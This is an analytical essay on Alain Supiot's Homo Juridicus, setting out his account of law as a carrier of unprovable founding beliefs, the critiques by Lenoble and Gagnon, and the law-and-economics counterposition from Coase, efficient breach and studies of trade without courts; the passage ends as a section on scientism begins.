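# Alain Supiot's Homo Juridicus and its case for law as a limit on science, markets and machines

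## The book, its author and its vocabulary

*Homo Juridicus* is a work of legal philosophy by the French labour lawyer Alain Supiot. Its subtitle, *On the Anthropological Function of the Law*, refers to law's part in making a biological being into a member of a world of shared meaning. Supiot argues that law in the West does this by carrying beliefs that nobody can prove, such as the belief that human beings are equal. In his view, neither science nor economics can supply such beliefs, and a society that looks to either for its rules puts the idea of a person at risk.

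Supiot took his doctorate at Bordeaux in 1979, taught at Poitiers and then at Nantes, and from 2012 to 2019 held a chair at the Collège de France, the Paris institution whose professors lecture to the general public. Lawyers outside France know him mostly for the Supiot Report (*Au-delà de l'emploi*, 1999; *Beyond Employment* in English). Tor Krever recounts in New Left Review that it came out of an inquiry into the conditions and prospects of work, which Supiot chaired for the European Commission. The report started from the postulate that the economy should adapt to human needs, whereas policy at the time was mostly meant to make people adapt to the market.

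One reviewer, the Quebec researcher Gagnon (2006), found it surprising in *Sur la fonction anthropologique du droit* that a specialist in employment should turn to kinship and the nature of the person. The subjects are connected, though, because nobody can detach labour from the worker who performs it, as Supiot (2000) points out in *The Dogmatic Foundations of the Market*. Ordinary contract law can treat buyer and seller as abstractions, but an employee who sells eight hours of work also brings a body and a mind. A labour lawyer therefore has to deal with the line between persons and things in practice, in a way that a specialist in the sale of goods does not.

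### The plan of the book and where it came from

Seuil published the French original in 2005 and a paperback in 2009. Verso published Saskia Brown's English translation in 2007 and reissued it in 2017. *Publications* (Supiot, 2026) lists eleven translations in ten languages, including two in Portuguese. The most recent is the 2019 Chinese translation.

*Homo Juridicus* has a prologue and six chapters in two parts. According to Fernandes (2006), Supiot argues in the prologue that lawyers who want to keep considerations of justice out of legal analysis show a "fundamental unrealism", because they think they are being hard-headed but leave out part of what they study.

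The first part, "Legal Dogma: Our Founding Beliefs", opens with a chapter on the human being as *imago Dei*, the image of God. Supiot argues that the Western idea of the person (unique yet like everyone else, sovereign yet subject to law, mind yet also matter) has religious roots and still needs someone to vouch for it. In the second chapter, he argues that Europeans once believed a single divine law governed both nature and society, then learned to distinguish scientific laws from human ones, and now risk letting scientific laws absorb human ones. In the third, he argues that a contract binds only because a third party guarantees the promise, and that when this third party weakens, people fall back on personal allegiance to the strong. He calls this refeudalisation.

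The second part of the book, "Legal Technique: the Resources of Interpretation", begins with chapter four, where Supiot argues that law changes with technical progress and also makes it liveable by setting limits to it. In chapter five he traces the shift from government to "governance", in which targets and expert standards replace commands that a sovereign issues and answers for. He later called the outcome governance by numbers. In chapter six he argues that human rights are a Western creed, and that other peoples should be free to interpret and enrich them instead of receiving them as a finished truth. The chapter's headings in the Lisbon edition of *Homo Juridicus* (2006) name three ways of getting this wrong: messianism, which would impose the creed on everyone to the letter; communitarianism, which would keep it as a mark of Western superiority; and scientism, the belief that science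 can tell a society what its rules should be.

Much of the book's material was in print before 2005, and the origins of the third chapter are the clearest. In June 2000 the organisers of a seminar at the London School of Economics invited Supiot to answer a paper on the economic justifications for labour law. He asked instead what justifies seeking an economic justification. Doing so, he said, assumes that economics is the proper basis for judging whether a legal rule is legitimate, and that assumption itself needs a foundation. The resulting article, "The Dogmatic Foundations of the Market", covers the spread of contract, the origins of the binding promise, the State as guarantor and refeudalisation, in the same order as the four headings of the book's third chapter.

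Some of the book's titles and headings also draw on Supiot's earlier work. "L'empire des lois ou les avatars d'une façon de penser" (2000), an essay in a volume honouring a Nantes colleague, gave the second chapter its title and first heading. The book's subtitle echoes "La fonction anthropologique du droit", a conversation with Olivier Mongin that the journal *Esprit* printed in February 2001. In an English article of 2003, Supiot asked whether human rights are a "credo or common resource", and both terms return as headings in the sixth chapter. This piecemeal growth may explain why, as Fernandes noticed, Supiot treats the anthropological function differently in each chapter, so that the reader has to piece together a definition from several partial ones.

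### Five words

*Dogma* is the word most likely to mislead, because everyday speech uses it as a reproach and Supiot does not. He uses it, or "dogmatic foundation", for a belief that a society takes on trust and reasons from. Such a belief gets its strength from being believed, and experience could not have established it. Equality is an example. People are unequal by any measurement, whether of height, strength or memory, yet an election counts their votes as equal. Moullier (2006), in *L'individu saisi par le droit*, quotes Supiot as saying that to picture each human being as unique and at the same time equal to all the others is "an act of faith" beyond the reach of any experimental science. Dogmas differ between societies and change over time, but Supiot holds that every society needs some. He denies that this commits him to natural law, the doctrine that valid rules exist in nature for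 reason to find, because he thinks natural law is itself something people have imagined.

*Heteronomy* means being bound by rules one did not make; its opposite is autonomy. English speakers, for example, did not choose the word "spade", but a speaker who insisted on a private vocabulary would become isolated without gaining any freedom. *Homo Juridicus* (Supiot, 2017) adds the example of the rule of the road. There is no reason to drive on the left rather than the right, but if all drivers decided for themselves at each moment, millions would die. The English jurist Henry Sumner Maine held in 1861 that Western law had moved from status, which others assign, to contract, which people choose, and many after him read this as progress from heteronomy to autonomy. In the 2000 article, Supiot replies that the freedom to contract depends on a "highly heteronomous rule", the rule that agreements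 must be kept. Two parties cannot create this rule by agreeing to it, since their agreement would bind them only if the rule already held.

An *institution* here means a set of established meanings that gives people an identity and a place, more than it means a building or an organisation. Gagnon observes that sociologists and anthropologists have long used the word this way, and mentions the family, which determines descent, and the State, which determines citizenship. A complete biological description of a newborn child would not include the facts that she is somebody's daughter, bears a certain surname and belongs to a certain country. Those facts hold because a society has instituted them. They also begin to make her a legal subject, someone bound by law who can in time act, promise and answer for her acts under it. Supiot also applies the verb "institute" to thought. He calls the process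 by which a society brings its members to think and speak within common limits the institution of reason.

The *guarantor* is the third party that stands behind people's identities and promises. Supiot explains it through the history of the contract. Roman law, as a rule, gave no legal effect to a bare promise, so the parties needed a solemn form of words, an oath or the handing over of a thing. Medieval Church lawyers reasoned instead that, before an all-seeing God, a simple promise commits a Christian as much as an oath does, so breaking one is a sin against truth. This moral rule began to turn into a legal one in the thirteenth century. Since the Enlightenment, the State has replaced God as guarantor. Money is an everyday example, since a banknote has value only among people who trust what stands behind it. Supiot cites the motto on the dollar, "In God we trust".

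*Technique* covers any means, material or not, that gets its meaning from the result it serves. A carved stick is a technique, and for Supiot so is law. Law's purpose is to make other techniques bearable for the people who live with them, and Gagnon cites Supiot's phrase for this, a "technique for humanising technique". For example, factory machines could run all night but workers could not, so the law limited the working day.

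The book's two parts are named for dogma and technique, and most of its difficulty lies in understanding how the two fit together. For Supiot, law is a tool that people design and adapt for their purposes, and it also carries the beliefs by which they judge which purposes are worth having. Moullier considers this pair of concepts the book's most valuable contribution. He is less reliable on the scope of the argument, because he writes as though Supiot thought every society needed law. On Gagnon's narrower reading, every society needs what Supiot calls justice, a picture of the world in which each person has a place, and law is the Western way of providing it. Gagnon notes that Confucian China relied more on rites and manners, though he thinks Supiot underrates the school of Chinese thinkers who did put their faith in law. Supiot's first chapter supports Gagnon's reading, since it lists language,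 customs, religion and rites beside law as founding norms of human life. The anthropological function mentioned in the subtitle is therefore universal, but the subtitle rather obscures the fact that law is one of several ways to perform it.

### Legendre and the other sources

The idea that dogma belongs to the structure of every society comes from Pierre Legendre, a French legal historian and psychoanalyst. When Supiot first calls his approach "dogmatic", in the 2000 article, a footnote cites two of Legendre's books, one of them an introduction to what Legendre called the dogmatic spaces of industry. The phrase is a provocation to modern industrial societies, which suppose that they have outgrown dogma. Legendre held that they still have their own but no longer recognise it. Moullier explains that Supiot also took from Legendre the conception of law summed up in the Latin tag *vitam instituere*,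 to institute life, in which law's first task is to give each newcomer a place in a line of descent. The two men also worked together. Supiot wrote on the nature of the wage-earner for a volume that Legendre edited in 1995, and in 2014 a series that Supiot directed published Legendre's *Tour du monde des concepts*.

Drawing on Legendre carries risks. Legendre maintained that dogmatic systems can only negotiate, not hold a dialogue, and Moullier fears that talk of foundations may freeze cultures into origins more mythical than real and lead to a "clash of civilisations". Supiot seems to have seen the danger. *¿Llamar a la razón al poder?* (Krever, 2011) reports that his sixth chapter compares the great systems of belief to Hokusai's thirty-six views of Mount Fuji, each of which conveys something different about the same mountain, and to languages, none truer than another and all open to translation.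 This view is more hopeful than Legendre's, though the analogy does not by itself show that two legal orders can be translated. Supiot also chose his own targets. On Verso's page for *Homo Juridicus*, the historian Perry Anderson credits him with turning the idea of dogmatic foundations on the free market and human rights, two creeds whose followers do not usually think of them as creeds.

Hannah Arendt, the political theorist, is the other major influence. Supiot takes from her study of totalitarianism the claim that the first essential step towards total domination is to kill the legal person in man, so that what remains can be handled as a thing. More surprisingly, he also draws on the philosopher Auguste Comte, for whom dogmatism is the normal state of the human mind and scepticism a passage between two dogmatisms. His account of language comes partly from the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure.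 Karl Polanyi and Louis Dumont provide the history of the belief in a self-standing market, and the anthropologist Marcel Mauss the idea that even in gift exchange a third element, the spirit of the thing given, ensures that the recipient gives something back. Gagnon thinks the strongest influence is Marx, whom Supiot hardly names. This is plausible for Supiot's view of the market, but he also objects to Marxist accounts of law because they make law a by-product of economic forces, and he makes the same complaint against the free-market economists.

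The year after the London seminar, Supiot (2001) opened *Grandeur et petitesses des professeurs de droit*, an article on law teachers, by remarking that "Efficiency" (he used the English word) was tending to replace justice as the criterion for judging law. He added that defining the just was probably an insoluble problem, which he would prudently leave aside. His opponents, chiefly the law and economics school, can fairly ask why anyone should prefer a standard that its own defender declines to define over one that allows comparison and measurement. They see law as a tool that the sciences can explain and help to improve.

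Supiot himself says that law is a technique, so he cannot answer by denying that it is a tool. The dispute is over whether law is also something that science and technique cannot provide, because anyone who uses them already relies on it. An economist who calculates the most efficient rule of contract takes for granted that there are persons who can own, promise and be held to account. Supiot calls these persons "dogmatic constructions". If he is right, the economist relies on law before starting to assess it. But if persons and promises are only useful arrangements, which a science of behaviour could explain and perhaps replace with better ones, then his dogmas are tools like any other.

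## Supiot's position: people become rational through law

Supiot's argument has five steps, beginning with how children learn to speak and ending with his claim that economists rely on law before they assess it.

1. Speech requires rules that no speaker chose. Language frees children from the here and now, so that with a few whispered words a heap of sand becomes a fortress. The words can do this only because they already have a meaning for other people. Innovators are no exception. Supiot quotes Saussure's remark that a philosopher who discards all earlier notions must still classify the new ones in the terms of the existing language. Krever, in *Calling Power to Reason*, quotes the conclusion that without "this radical heteronomy, we would have no autonomy".

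2. People acquire reason by sharing meaning. By reason Supiot means the ability to tell what one imagines from what is there, and to agree about it with others. Nobody has it at birth. The imagination knows no limits, whereas biological life has three (birth, sex and death), and children become rational by making sense of them. Understanding that her parents came before her gives a child the idea of a cause. Understanding that she embodies only half of humanity gives her the idea of a part and a whole. Understanding that the world will outlive her gives her the idea of a norm, a constraint she cannot alter.

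3. Shared meaning rests on beliefs that nobody can prove. Scientists ask how things happen and leave aside what they are for, and they already have to assume that people can agree on a description of what they observe. Supiot cites Tocqueville, who wrote that dogmatic beliefs change their form and object but never disappear, because people will always take some opinions on trust. He also cites Comte's observation that even revolutionaries gave a dogmatic form to ideas that were purely critical. His standard example is the American Declaration of Independence of 1776, whose signatories called human equality and inalienable rights "self-evident". In an interview, Supiot (2022), in *L'imaginaire juridique, représentations collectives, us et coutumes*, explains that self-evident truths of this kind are truths nobody can demonstrate.

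4. Western law carries these beliefs by treating every human being as an individual, a subject and a person.

5. Someone or something must guarantee this status, because people cannot confer it on themselves.

The first three steps apply to any society, but the last two apply only to the West. The argument is therefore easiest to challenge where it moves from the general need for shared beliefs to the particular beliefs and institutions of Western law.

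### Individual, subject and person

All three terms have a double sense, which Supiot traces to the Christian idea that God made man in his own image. God is one and indivisible, is sovereign, and can create by his word; in Christ, he is also spirit made flesh. Human beings resemble him in each respect but are not God. Their dignity comes from their Creator, so all of them share it. Lenoble (2014), in *Le droit selon le modèle de la loi de la loi*, quotes the passage where Supiot draws the consequences.

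An individual is unique but also like all the others, which is how people who differ in every measurable way come to have equal votes. A subject is both sovereign and subjected. For example, a tenant who signs a lease makes a rule for herself that she then has to obey. A person is both mind and matter, which is why even secular States do not let people treat a corpse as refuse.

Supiot argues that this construction survived the decline of religion. The declarations of rights kept all three attributes and their double senses. The law of persons stopped mentioning God, but people still needed an authority to vouch for who they were. He adds that science cannot take over this role, because it depends on the same construction. A psychologist who studies human beings has to regard them as objects and herself as a subject capable of knowledge.

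This is persuasive as history, but the belief had other sources. The Roman jurist Ulpian, who was not a Christian, wrote around the year 200 that all men are equal by natural law. Supiot could fairly reply that Ulpian's sentence freed no slaves, but Christian States also kept slaves for many centuries after adopting the doctrine of the image of God. The doctrine may have supplied the vocabulary of equal persons without being enough to produce equal treatment.

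### The binding promise

The guarantor's role is easiest to see in the history of contract, where Supiot can trace a documented sequence. Roman jurists gave no legal effect to a bare promise. They recognised only separate types of contract, each with its own source of binding force. The solemn words of the *stipulatio*, for example, had religious roots. Under the archaic *nexum*, debtors entered a kind of servitude and may have received a bronze ingot to hold until they paid. Later jurists added more exceptions, but Supiot notes that nobody revoked the rule against bare promises, even under Justinian in the sixth century.

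The canon lawyers of the medieval Church reversed it, and opposed oaths in business as superfluous. Their rule, *pacta sunt servanda* (agreements must be kept), prevailed in France only in the first half of the sixteenth century. The drafters of the Napoleonic Code gave it its modern form in Article 1134, under which agreements "légalement formées" (lawfully made) take the place of law for the parties. (The English version of Supiot's article has "on a basis of equality" here, which looks like a translator's mistake and hides the requirement of lawfulness.) The parties make law for each other, but only within the State's law, as they once did within God's. Likewise, under the Rome Convention of 1980, the parties to an international contract may choose which country's law governs it, but some law must govern it.

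This history shows that religious belief led lawyers to the idea that promises in general are binding, but promises may no longer need belief, since courts and bailiffs might be enough to enforce them. Supiot answers that if people keep their word only when it suits them, their word becomes worthless and their society becomes more violent and more heavily policed. This is a prediction about behaviour, which the history of canon law cannot confirm.

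Contract also differs from language in what people can gain by breaking the rules. A speaker who misuses a word is misunderstood at once, so the rules of a language largely maintain themselves without a guarantor. A debtor, however, may gain by breaking a promise. The need for a guarantor therefore comes from the chance to gain by breaking rules, not from living under rules one did not choose, and it is greatest among strangers.

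### Giri

Supiot uses Japan as an example of people binding themselves without relying on words. *Giri*, roughly duty or moral debt, attaches to a relationship rather than a promise. If a merchant agrees to deliver rice at a fixed price and the harvest fails, a strict law of contract requires him to deliver or pay damages. Under giri, a buyer who insisted would be at fault, because decent people do not demand what has become ruinous for the other side. The relationship also continues after the agreement has been carried out. A return favour shows that the debtor has not forgotten and keeps the bond alive. What each party owes varies with age and social class.

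Giri survived when Japan imported Western contract law, first from France, then from Germany and the United States. According to Supiot, the Japanese used contract to trade with foreigners and kept giri among themselves, most visibly in companies that offered lifetime employment behind a formal law of contract. He contrasts this with Russia after communism, where foreign experts preached the free market to people who had little faith that promises were legally binding. In his view, this prepared the ground for mafias.

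Some of the evidence for this contrast is thin. Supiot relies partly on Japanese jurists, but also on *The Chrysanthemum and the Sword* (1946) by the American anthropologist Ruth Benedict, who wrote it without having visited Japan. He reports that Japan had one lawyer for every 10,000 inhabitants and the United States one for every 300, and takes this as proof that giri persisted. But the number of lawyers also depends on how many a State admits to the profession. He concedes that contract was slowly gaining ground in Japanese society, and that American theorists of long-term contracts had learned from Japan.

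If the contrast is even roughly right, the argument applies to contract but not to social obligation in general. Contract needs a guarantor of the spoken word, but in Japan honour and the good opinion of others did much to hold people to their obligations without one.

### Human rights as a common resource

Supiot holds that every society reasons from its own unproved beliefs, but that people from different societies still have things to discuss, because where a belief comes from does not determine who may use it. Human rights began as a Western creed, and he calls them one of the finest expressions of Western thought. Others can still adopt and change them, as Europeans themselves did.

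The European precedent is the welfare State. The rights of 1789 protected individuals, but a worker who had to accept any wage on offer could make little use of the freedom to contract. Labour law, trade union rights and social security later gave workers the means to exercise their freedoms. Gagnon explains that Supiot regards this as an interpretation of the original rights that brought out their full meaning. Supiot also points to the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights of 1981, which, as Moullier notes, places the family and the people beside the individual and the State.

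Supiot rejects messianism, communitarianism and scientism as fundamentalist readings, and all three rule out this kind of revision. Messianists want to impose the literal text, which covers individual rights but leaves out social ones. Communitarians leave other peoples with nothing to contribute. Believers in scientism reduce the rights to what economics and biology supposedly teach, and expect every nation to submit.

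Moullier quotes the dilemma that countries of the South face when others present human rights to them as scientific truth. They must choose between giving up what they are and giving up any transformation.

Child labour shows what Supiot wants instead. In his view, a flat ban would ruin many poor communities and cut children off from their own culture, so he would have lawyers develop the idea of "decent work" to suit a child's needs and abilities. This approach is risky, because an employer who profits from children can also appeal to local culture. Gagnon recognises the problem and insists that each community's interpretation must remain open to challenge from inside and outside, because groups often invoke tradition to protect their privileges. Supiot's own remedy is to rely on institutions such as the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour standards, which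 he hopes could do internationally what the welfare State did at home.

### Lenoble on the law behind the law

Lenoble, a legal philosopher at Louvain, agrees that people are not all-powerful and that the ideology of contract encourages them to forget it. But he objects to Supiot's guarantor, an authority outside the law on which the law depends. Lenoble calls this a "law of the law" and thinks it contradicts Supiot's own starting point, that every mind is limited, because a guarantor pictured by a human mind cannot stand outside that mind's limits. He adds that Supiot, following Legendre, treats the need for such a figure as a finding of psychoanalysis, although the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan gave up the idea in 1959.

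Supiot holds only that societies have to posit a guarantor. If he believed that one exists independently of human thought, the logical objection would be decisive. In his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, *The Grandeur and Misery of the Social State*, he argues that the norm by which an organism functions lies in its own existence, whereas a society has to place its norm outside itself. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen traced the validity of all laws to a basic norm that lawyers presuppose. Supiot credits him with understanding that a society's norm has to lie outside it, but faults him for leaving values and facts out of his theory.

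People who learn from this defence that their guarantor is a postulate may stop trusting it. Supiot worries about this too. In the 2022 interview he borrows from the poet Paul Valéry the thought that a settled order gives clever people the leisure to criticise the ideals that keep it in place. A book explaining that equality is an act of faith adds to that criticism, even if its author does not intend it to.

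Lenoble also has a practical objection, which is harder to answer. What a legal rule achieves depends on how people apply it, and no foundation can settle its effects in advance. He argues that Supiot therefore misreads the spread of negotiated rules. The central agencies of the New Deal had failed to deliver the liberty and equality they promised, partly because they lacked the expert knowledge they claimed to have, so from the late 1950s American reformers turned to more decentralised regulation. Lenoble sees this turn to negotiation as an attempt to honour the founding beliefs, while Supiot sees negotiation mostly as a symptom of their decay. One of Lenoble's examples, however, supports Supiot rather well. In American public law litigation, the people affected by a school or prison policy work out a remedy together, but they do so before a judge, who acts as an impartial third party.

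### The dispute over family law

Gagnon accepts that societies need instituted meanings, and asks what follows from this for any particular rule. His example is same-sex parenthood, which was being disputed in France when the book appeared. Supporters of reform had argued from anthropology that family arrangements vary so widely that no single form can be necessary. Supiot rejected this inference, arguing that a kind of family is not desirable just because people can imagine or practise it, and that the question is not a scientific one in any case.

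Gagnon agrees, and then uses the same point against opponents of reform. Many of them in France claimed that anthropology and psychoanalysis had revealed a symbolic order, a fixed set of meanings that required a child to have a father and a mother. Gagnon answers them with a 2005 article in *Esprit* by the philosopher Pierre Zaoui. Zaoui argued that the human sciences establish only that people must exchange words, goods and marriage partners and must have some rules for doing so, not which rules they must have. In the same way, the need for a grammar doesn't show that it has to be French grammar. Gagnon concludes that a society may still choose to record a male and a female line of descent for every child, for instance to honour the equality of the sexes, but its members have to argue for this as a choice.

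Supiot does not always observe this restriction. In *Homo Juridicus* he cites demands to abolish the difference between the sexes as one of the "mad interpretations" that equality invites once it loses its institutional basis. In 2022 he cited President Macron's remark that a father is not necessarily a male, and said that at this point the imagination loses touch with reality. He accepts legal fictions as legitimate but requires them to be sustainable, meaning compatible with the continuation of human life.

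This standard does not decide the case in his favor. French law has allowed same-sex couples to adopt since 2013. Under that law a child still has parents she did not choose, the State still records and guarantees the tie, and the parents cannot withdraw from it as they could from a contract. The arrangement meets every formal condition in Supiot's argument. If he thinks it harms children or threatens human reproduction, he needs evidence, which would have to come from the sciences he has excluded from the dispute. Gagnon's objection therefore succeeds, because the anthropological argument can show that a society needs a law of descent but not what that law should contain.

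### Whether a society needs law at all

Gagnon's remaining criticism is that Supiot underrates the Chinese legalists, who relied on published rules and punishments. Drawing on the legal philosopher Bjarne Melkevik, Gagnon says that Confucianism supplied social ethics while legalism supplied administration, control and repression. But he adds that legalist law was not law in Supiot's sense, because it drew its authority from whoever held power and guaranteed nobody's rights. China therefore had laws for centuries while rites performed the anthropological function. The legalists count against Supiot's picture of China, but they support his view that commands alone are not enough to make people into legal subjects.

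In the 2022 interview Supiot replied to "careless" critics who had accused him of assuming a natural law. He said that natural law differs from other imagined systems by claiming to give a timeless and universal answer, whereas he considers only the problem universal. Every society has to reconcile minds that can imagine anything with bodies that live briefly and close together, so that people exchange words and not blows. This is a good answer to the charge as stated, but his remark about fathers in the same interview comes close to treating one solution as given by nature.

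He then made a larger concession, which supports Gagnon's narrower reading of the book. He conceded that law is not a necessary part of how a society institutes itself and has no monopoly on the anthropological function. Law separated from ritual and religion in ancient Rome, where it made room for laws of purely human origin, and it reached many other societies only recently. He had already moved in this direction in *The public–private relation in the context of today's refeudalization* (Supiot, 2013), where the rule of law is "the West's response" to a need common to all civilisations. He is less careful in the book itself. In a passage reproduced in Goodreads' *Homo Juridicus Quotes*, he writes that every society must develop a shared vision of justice to avoid civil war, and that the legal framework provides it.

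The concession makes Supiot's claim conditional. Modern societies have given law much of the work that rites and religion used to do, so they cannot safely weaken it unless something else takes over that work. He cannot claim that nobody becomes rational without law, since Confucian scholars reasoned perfectly well without it. The conditional claim is still substantial and applies to most of the world today, but it allows that something other than law might do this work. Someone who proposes to organise society around markets or scientific expertise therefore no longer has to refute the claim that law is indispensable, and Supiot has to explain why these substitutes would fail where rites succeeded.

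## The opposing view: law as an instrument of the economy

The law and economics school explains and judges legal rules by their economic efficiency. Its members want to know how people will behave under each rule, so that legislators and judges can keep the rules that do more good than harm. This aim is more modest than doing without law, which few of Supiot's opponents want, and it is harder to refute.

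*Law and Economics*, a textbook by Cooter and Ulen that Supiot cites at length, begins with an old definition of a law as an obligation backed by a state sanction. Legislators have always needed to know how a sanction would change behaviour, and until the 1960s lawyers answered from intuition and whatever facts they had. Economists treat the sanction as a price. People buy less of a good when its price rises, so they will presumably do less of anything when the penalty for it rises.

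Supiot quotes the three steps of a full analysis from an earlier edition. Economists first assume the people and firms involved pursue clear goals, such as profit or leisure. They then work out the equilibrium, the stable pattern of behaviour that results when everyone has responded to the rule and to each other. Finally, they judge the pattern's efficiency, roughly whether another rule would have left more value to share out.

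A clerk who considers embezzling money and has a one in ten chance of paying a $100,000 fine faces an expected cost of $10,000. A one in twenty chance of paying $200,000 has the same expected cost and should deter equally well, but the State needs fewer auditors and prosecutors. The economist Gary Becker concluded that for calculated crimes like this the State should spend little on detection and impose heavy fines. A lawyer may object that the few offenders who are caught are then punished more heavily because many others escape. Becker's calculation leaves this out, but a legislator who shares the objection can still use the calculation to estimate what a fairer policy would cost.

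The method works best when neither party is at fault. Cooter and Ulen imagine an oil company that has promised Middle Eastern oil to a European manufacturer. War prevents delivery, and the contract doesn't mention war. They ask which party could have guarded against the risk more cheaply. The manufacturer could have stored oil and the company could have arranged a backup supply from Venezuela, but the company works in the region and is probably the better judge of the danger, so the court should hold it liable. Firms that later sign such contracts will know which of them has to prepare. Supiot can explain why a promise binds, but not who should bear the loss when a war makes it impossible to keep.

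### Coase's cattle

The school's founding argument appears in *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960). Most economists had thought that a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbourhood should pay for the damage, pay a tax or move. Coase replied that the harm is reciprocal, since sparing the neighbours harms the factory. His main example is a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbour's unfenced crops, which sell at $1 a ton. Two steers destroy three tons a year and three steers destroy six, so the third steer costs $3 a year in lost crops.

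If the rancher is liable, he pays that $3 and keeps the third steer only if it earns him more. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it. Keeping the steer then means giving up the $3, so it costs him the same under either rule. The herd is therefore the same size, and the law affects only which neighbour ends up richer.

Coase assumed for this result that bargaining costs nothing. In practice it takes time and money, and some bargains never happen, so where the law places liability matters a good deal. Later scholars have often looked for the rule closest to what the parties would have agreed to if they could have bargained freely.

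### Breaking a promise for profit

Efficient breach offends Supiot more than any other part of the theory. Suppose a seller has promised goods to A for 100, payable on delivery. A values them at 120 and so expects to gain 20. Then B offers 150. The seller breaks the contract, sells to B, pays A 20 in damages and keeps 130 instead of 100. A is as well off as if the goods had been delivered, and they go to the buyer who will pay more for them.

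If B had offered only 110, the seller would have kept 90 after paying damages and would have done better to deliver to A. A seller who must compensate A for the lost gain will break the contract only if B offers more than the goods are worth to A, which is exactly when an economist wants the goods to go to B. The idea also fits what common-law courts already did. They usually award money and order delivery only in special cases, and the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes had argued in 1897 that a duty to keep a contract means only that one must pay damages for breaking it.

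For Supiot, this theory "strips even the spoken word of its binding force". To give one's word is to give up the right to reconsider when a better offer comes, so a promise that can be broken for a price is no longer a given word. In the example, A thought he had bought goods, but under the theory he had bought either the goods or 20, at the seller's choice. Supiot also cites Daniel Friedmann's *The Efficient Breach Fallacy* (1989), which argues that the same reasoning would let a man sell his neighbour's belongings to a higher bidder, provided he paid the neighbour their value.

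Economists can reply that A probably paid less because the seller kept a way out. But the theory also has problems on its own terms. If the goods were worth 160 to A, but A could prove only 120 in court, the sale to B would destroy value. Full damages also encourage A to rely too much on the contract, a problem that the chapter summary in Stanford University Press's *Table of Contents for The Economic Approach to Law, Third Edition* lists alongside the benefits of efficient breach. For example, A might spend 10 on equipment that adds 12 to the value of the goods but is useless without them. If the chance of breach is one in four, the equipment is worth only 9 on average, so buying it is wasteful, but A buys it anyway because the damages will include the 12 if the seller breaches.

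Coase's argument further weakens the case for letting the seller break the contract and pay damages. If A could insist on delivery, the seller would offer A something between 20 and 50 to be released from the contract. The goods would still reach B, but A would share in the extra 30. The case for letting the seller out therefore depends on negotiation being slower or more expensive than paying damages, which will be true in some trades and not in others. French law generally lets a disappointed buyer insist on performance, and France still has a market economy. Where the parties can easily talk to each other, efficiency does not determine who should get the 30. Supiot's answer is that the promise had already given A a right to the goods.

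### What a market takes for granted

Supiot's main reply challenges the school's whole method. Anthony Kronman and Richard Posner, two of the school's leading figures, had treated trade as a given fact of economic life and contract law as only a way to make it easier. In the 2000 article, Supiot argues that trade itself depends on law, because it needs persons, things that are separate from persons, and a guarantor of promises. Law creates all three, so economics cannot be their foundation.

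The labour market is his best example. Workers have to live, learn and raise children between one sale of their labour and the next, and a market that ignored this would run out of workers. It also needs employers, but when a company splits itself into subsidiaries and subcontractors, its staff may be unable to tell which of these owes them their wages, and labour law has to identify an employer.

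Coase concedes much of this. He says market transactions are impossible without an "initial delimitation of rights", because the rancher and the farmer can't bargain over the damage until they know who is liable for it.

But an economist can still ask where the rights came from. Harold Demsetz argued in 1967 that the Montagnais of Labrador had begun to divide their hunting grounds among families when the fur trade made beaver valuable enough to overhunt. If he was right, economic pressure produced the property rights on which later trade relied. Supiot also says little in his reply about how to choose between two rules of contract once persons and promises exist. He has shown that economists depend on legal ideas, but they can accept this and still measure the effects of each rule.

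### Trade without courts

Whether trade needs a guarantor is partly a question of fact, and the best-known test is the American legal scholar Robert Ellickson's study of ranchers and their neighbours in Shasta County, California, in the 1980s. In some parts of the county the law made owners liable for damage by stray cattle, and in others it mostly did not. Ellickson reported in *Order Without Law* (1991) that the difference hardly affected how neighbours settled their disputes. Nearly everyone thought that a good neighbour controls his animals and makes up for the damage they do. People kept rough mental track of favours and lapses. They answered a persistent offender with gossip, then with threats against his cattle, and very seldom with a lawsuit.

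These findings are awkward for Coase's readers, since the ranchers did not bargain from their legal rights, and for Supiot, since they kept order without the State's help. But the ranchers expected to live beside one another for years. When a motorist hit a cow on the highway, the parties were often strangers with insurers, and the formal law mattered much more. The ranchers also held their land under titles that the State recognised.

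Long-distance trade is a harder test, because a merchant can't watch an agent overseas. The economist Avner Greif studied the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century and left many letters in a Cairo synagogue. In articles from 1989 onwards, he argued that they controlled their agents through reputation. An agent who cheated one member of the group would lose the business of all of them, so agents had a reason to be honest even where courts were slow or far away.

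Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie re-examined the evidence in 2012 and disputed this. They found that the traders used courts, entered into legal forms of partnership and worked with outsiders. They also found little sign of the collective boycott on which Greif's explanation depends. Greif replied the same year that many of their court cases had nothing to do with overseas trade, and that the law played only a marginal part in disciplining agents. The two sides still disagree about how much the courts mattered, but the Maghribis are no longer a clear case of commerce without law.

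Greif's explanation would be a problem for Supiot even if it were only partly right, because it derives trust from self-interest. An agent need not believe that promises are sacred if he expects to lose future customers by breaking them. Supiot could answer that the traders still had to agree on what counted as cheating and who belonged to the group, and that these standards already existed. This is fair, but it makes the guarantor much less imposing, since gossip among people with common customs can enforce promises, at least in a small group. Few economists would deny that customs help.

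### The driver and her lord

Supiot regards the large-scale return of personal ties, which he calls refeudalisation, as a danger. In the 2013 article, he contrasts government by laws, in which everyone obeys the same general rules, with government by men, in which people serve those above them and count on the loyalty of those below.

A delivery driver might leave a company's payroll and sign a new contract as an independent business. As an employee she took orders, and in return labour law limited her hours and insured her against illness and old age. Now she owns the van and plans her own day. But the company is her only customer and can take away her round if it is unhappy with her work, so she has to use her independence to serve it. Supiot compares such arrangements to vassalage, in which the vassal remained a free man but owed the use of his freedom to his lord. The round is rather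 like a fief, which a lord granted in exchange for service.

The feudal comparison captures something that the usual choice between "employee" and "self-employed" misses, but it describes the bond less accurately. A medieval lord owed his vassal protection, usually for life, whereas the company owes the driver very little and she can leave. The impartial third party also still exists. In March 2020 France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, ruled that an Uber driver was an employee and that his independence was fictitious. Supiot could reply that a court is a weak guarantor if it intervenes only after years of litigation. An economist would also want to know whether drivers earn more or less under the new contracts. In 2000 Supiot wrote that living and working conditions had often got worse, but he gave no figures.

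### Scientism and the legal person

Posner said that what interested him most in law and economics was its aspiration "to place the study of law on a scientific basis". Cooter and Ulen open their first chapter with the remark. Supiot sees scientism in this sort of ambition, and he thinks the twentieth century showed where it can lead.

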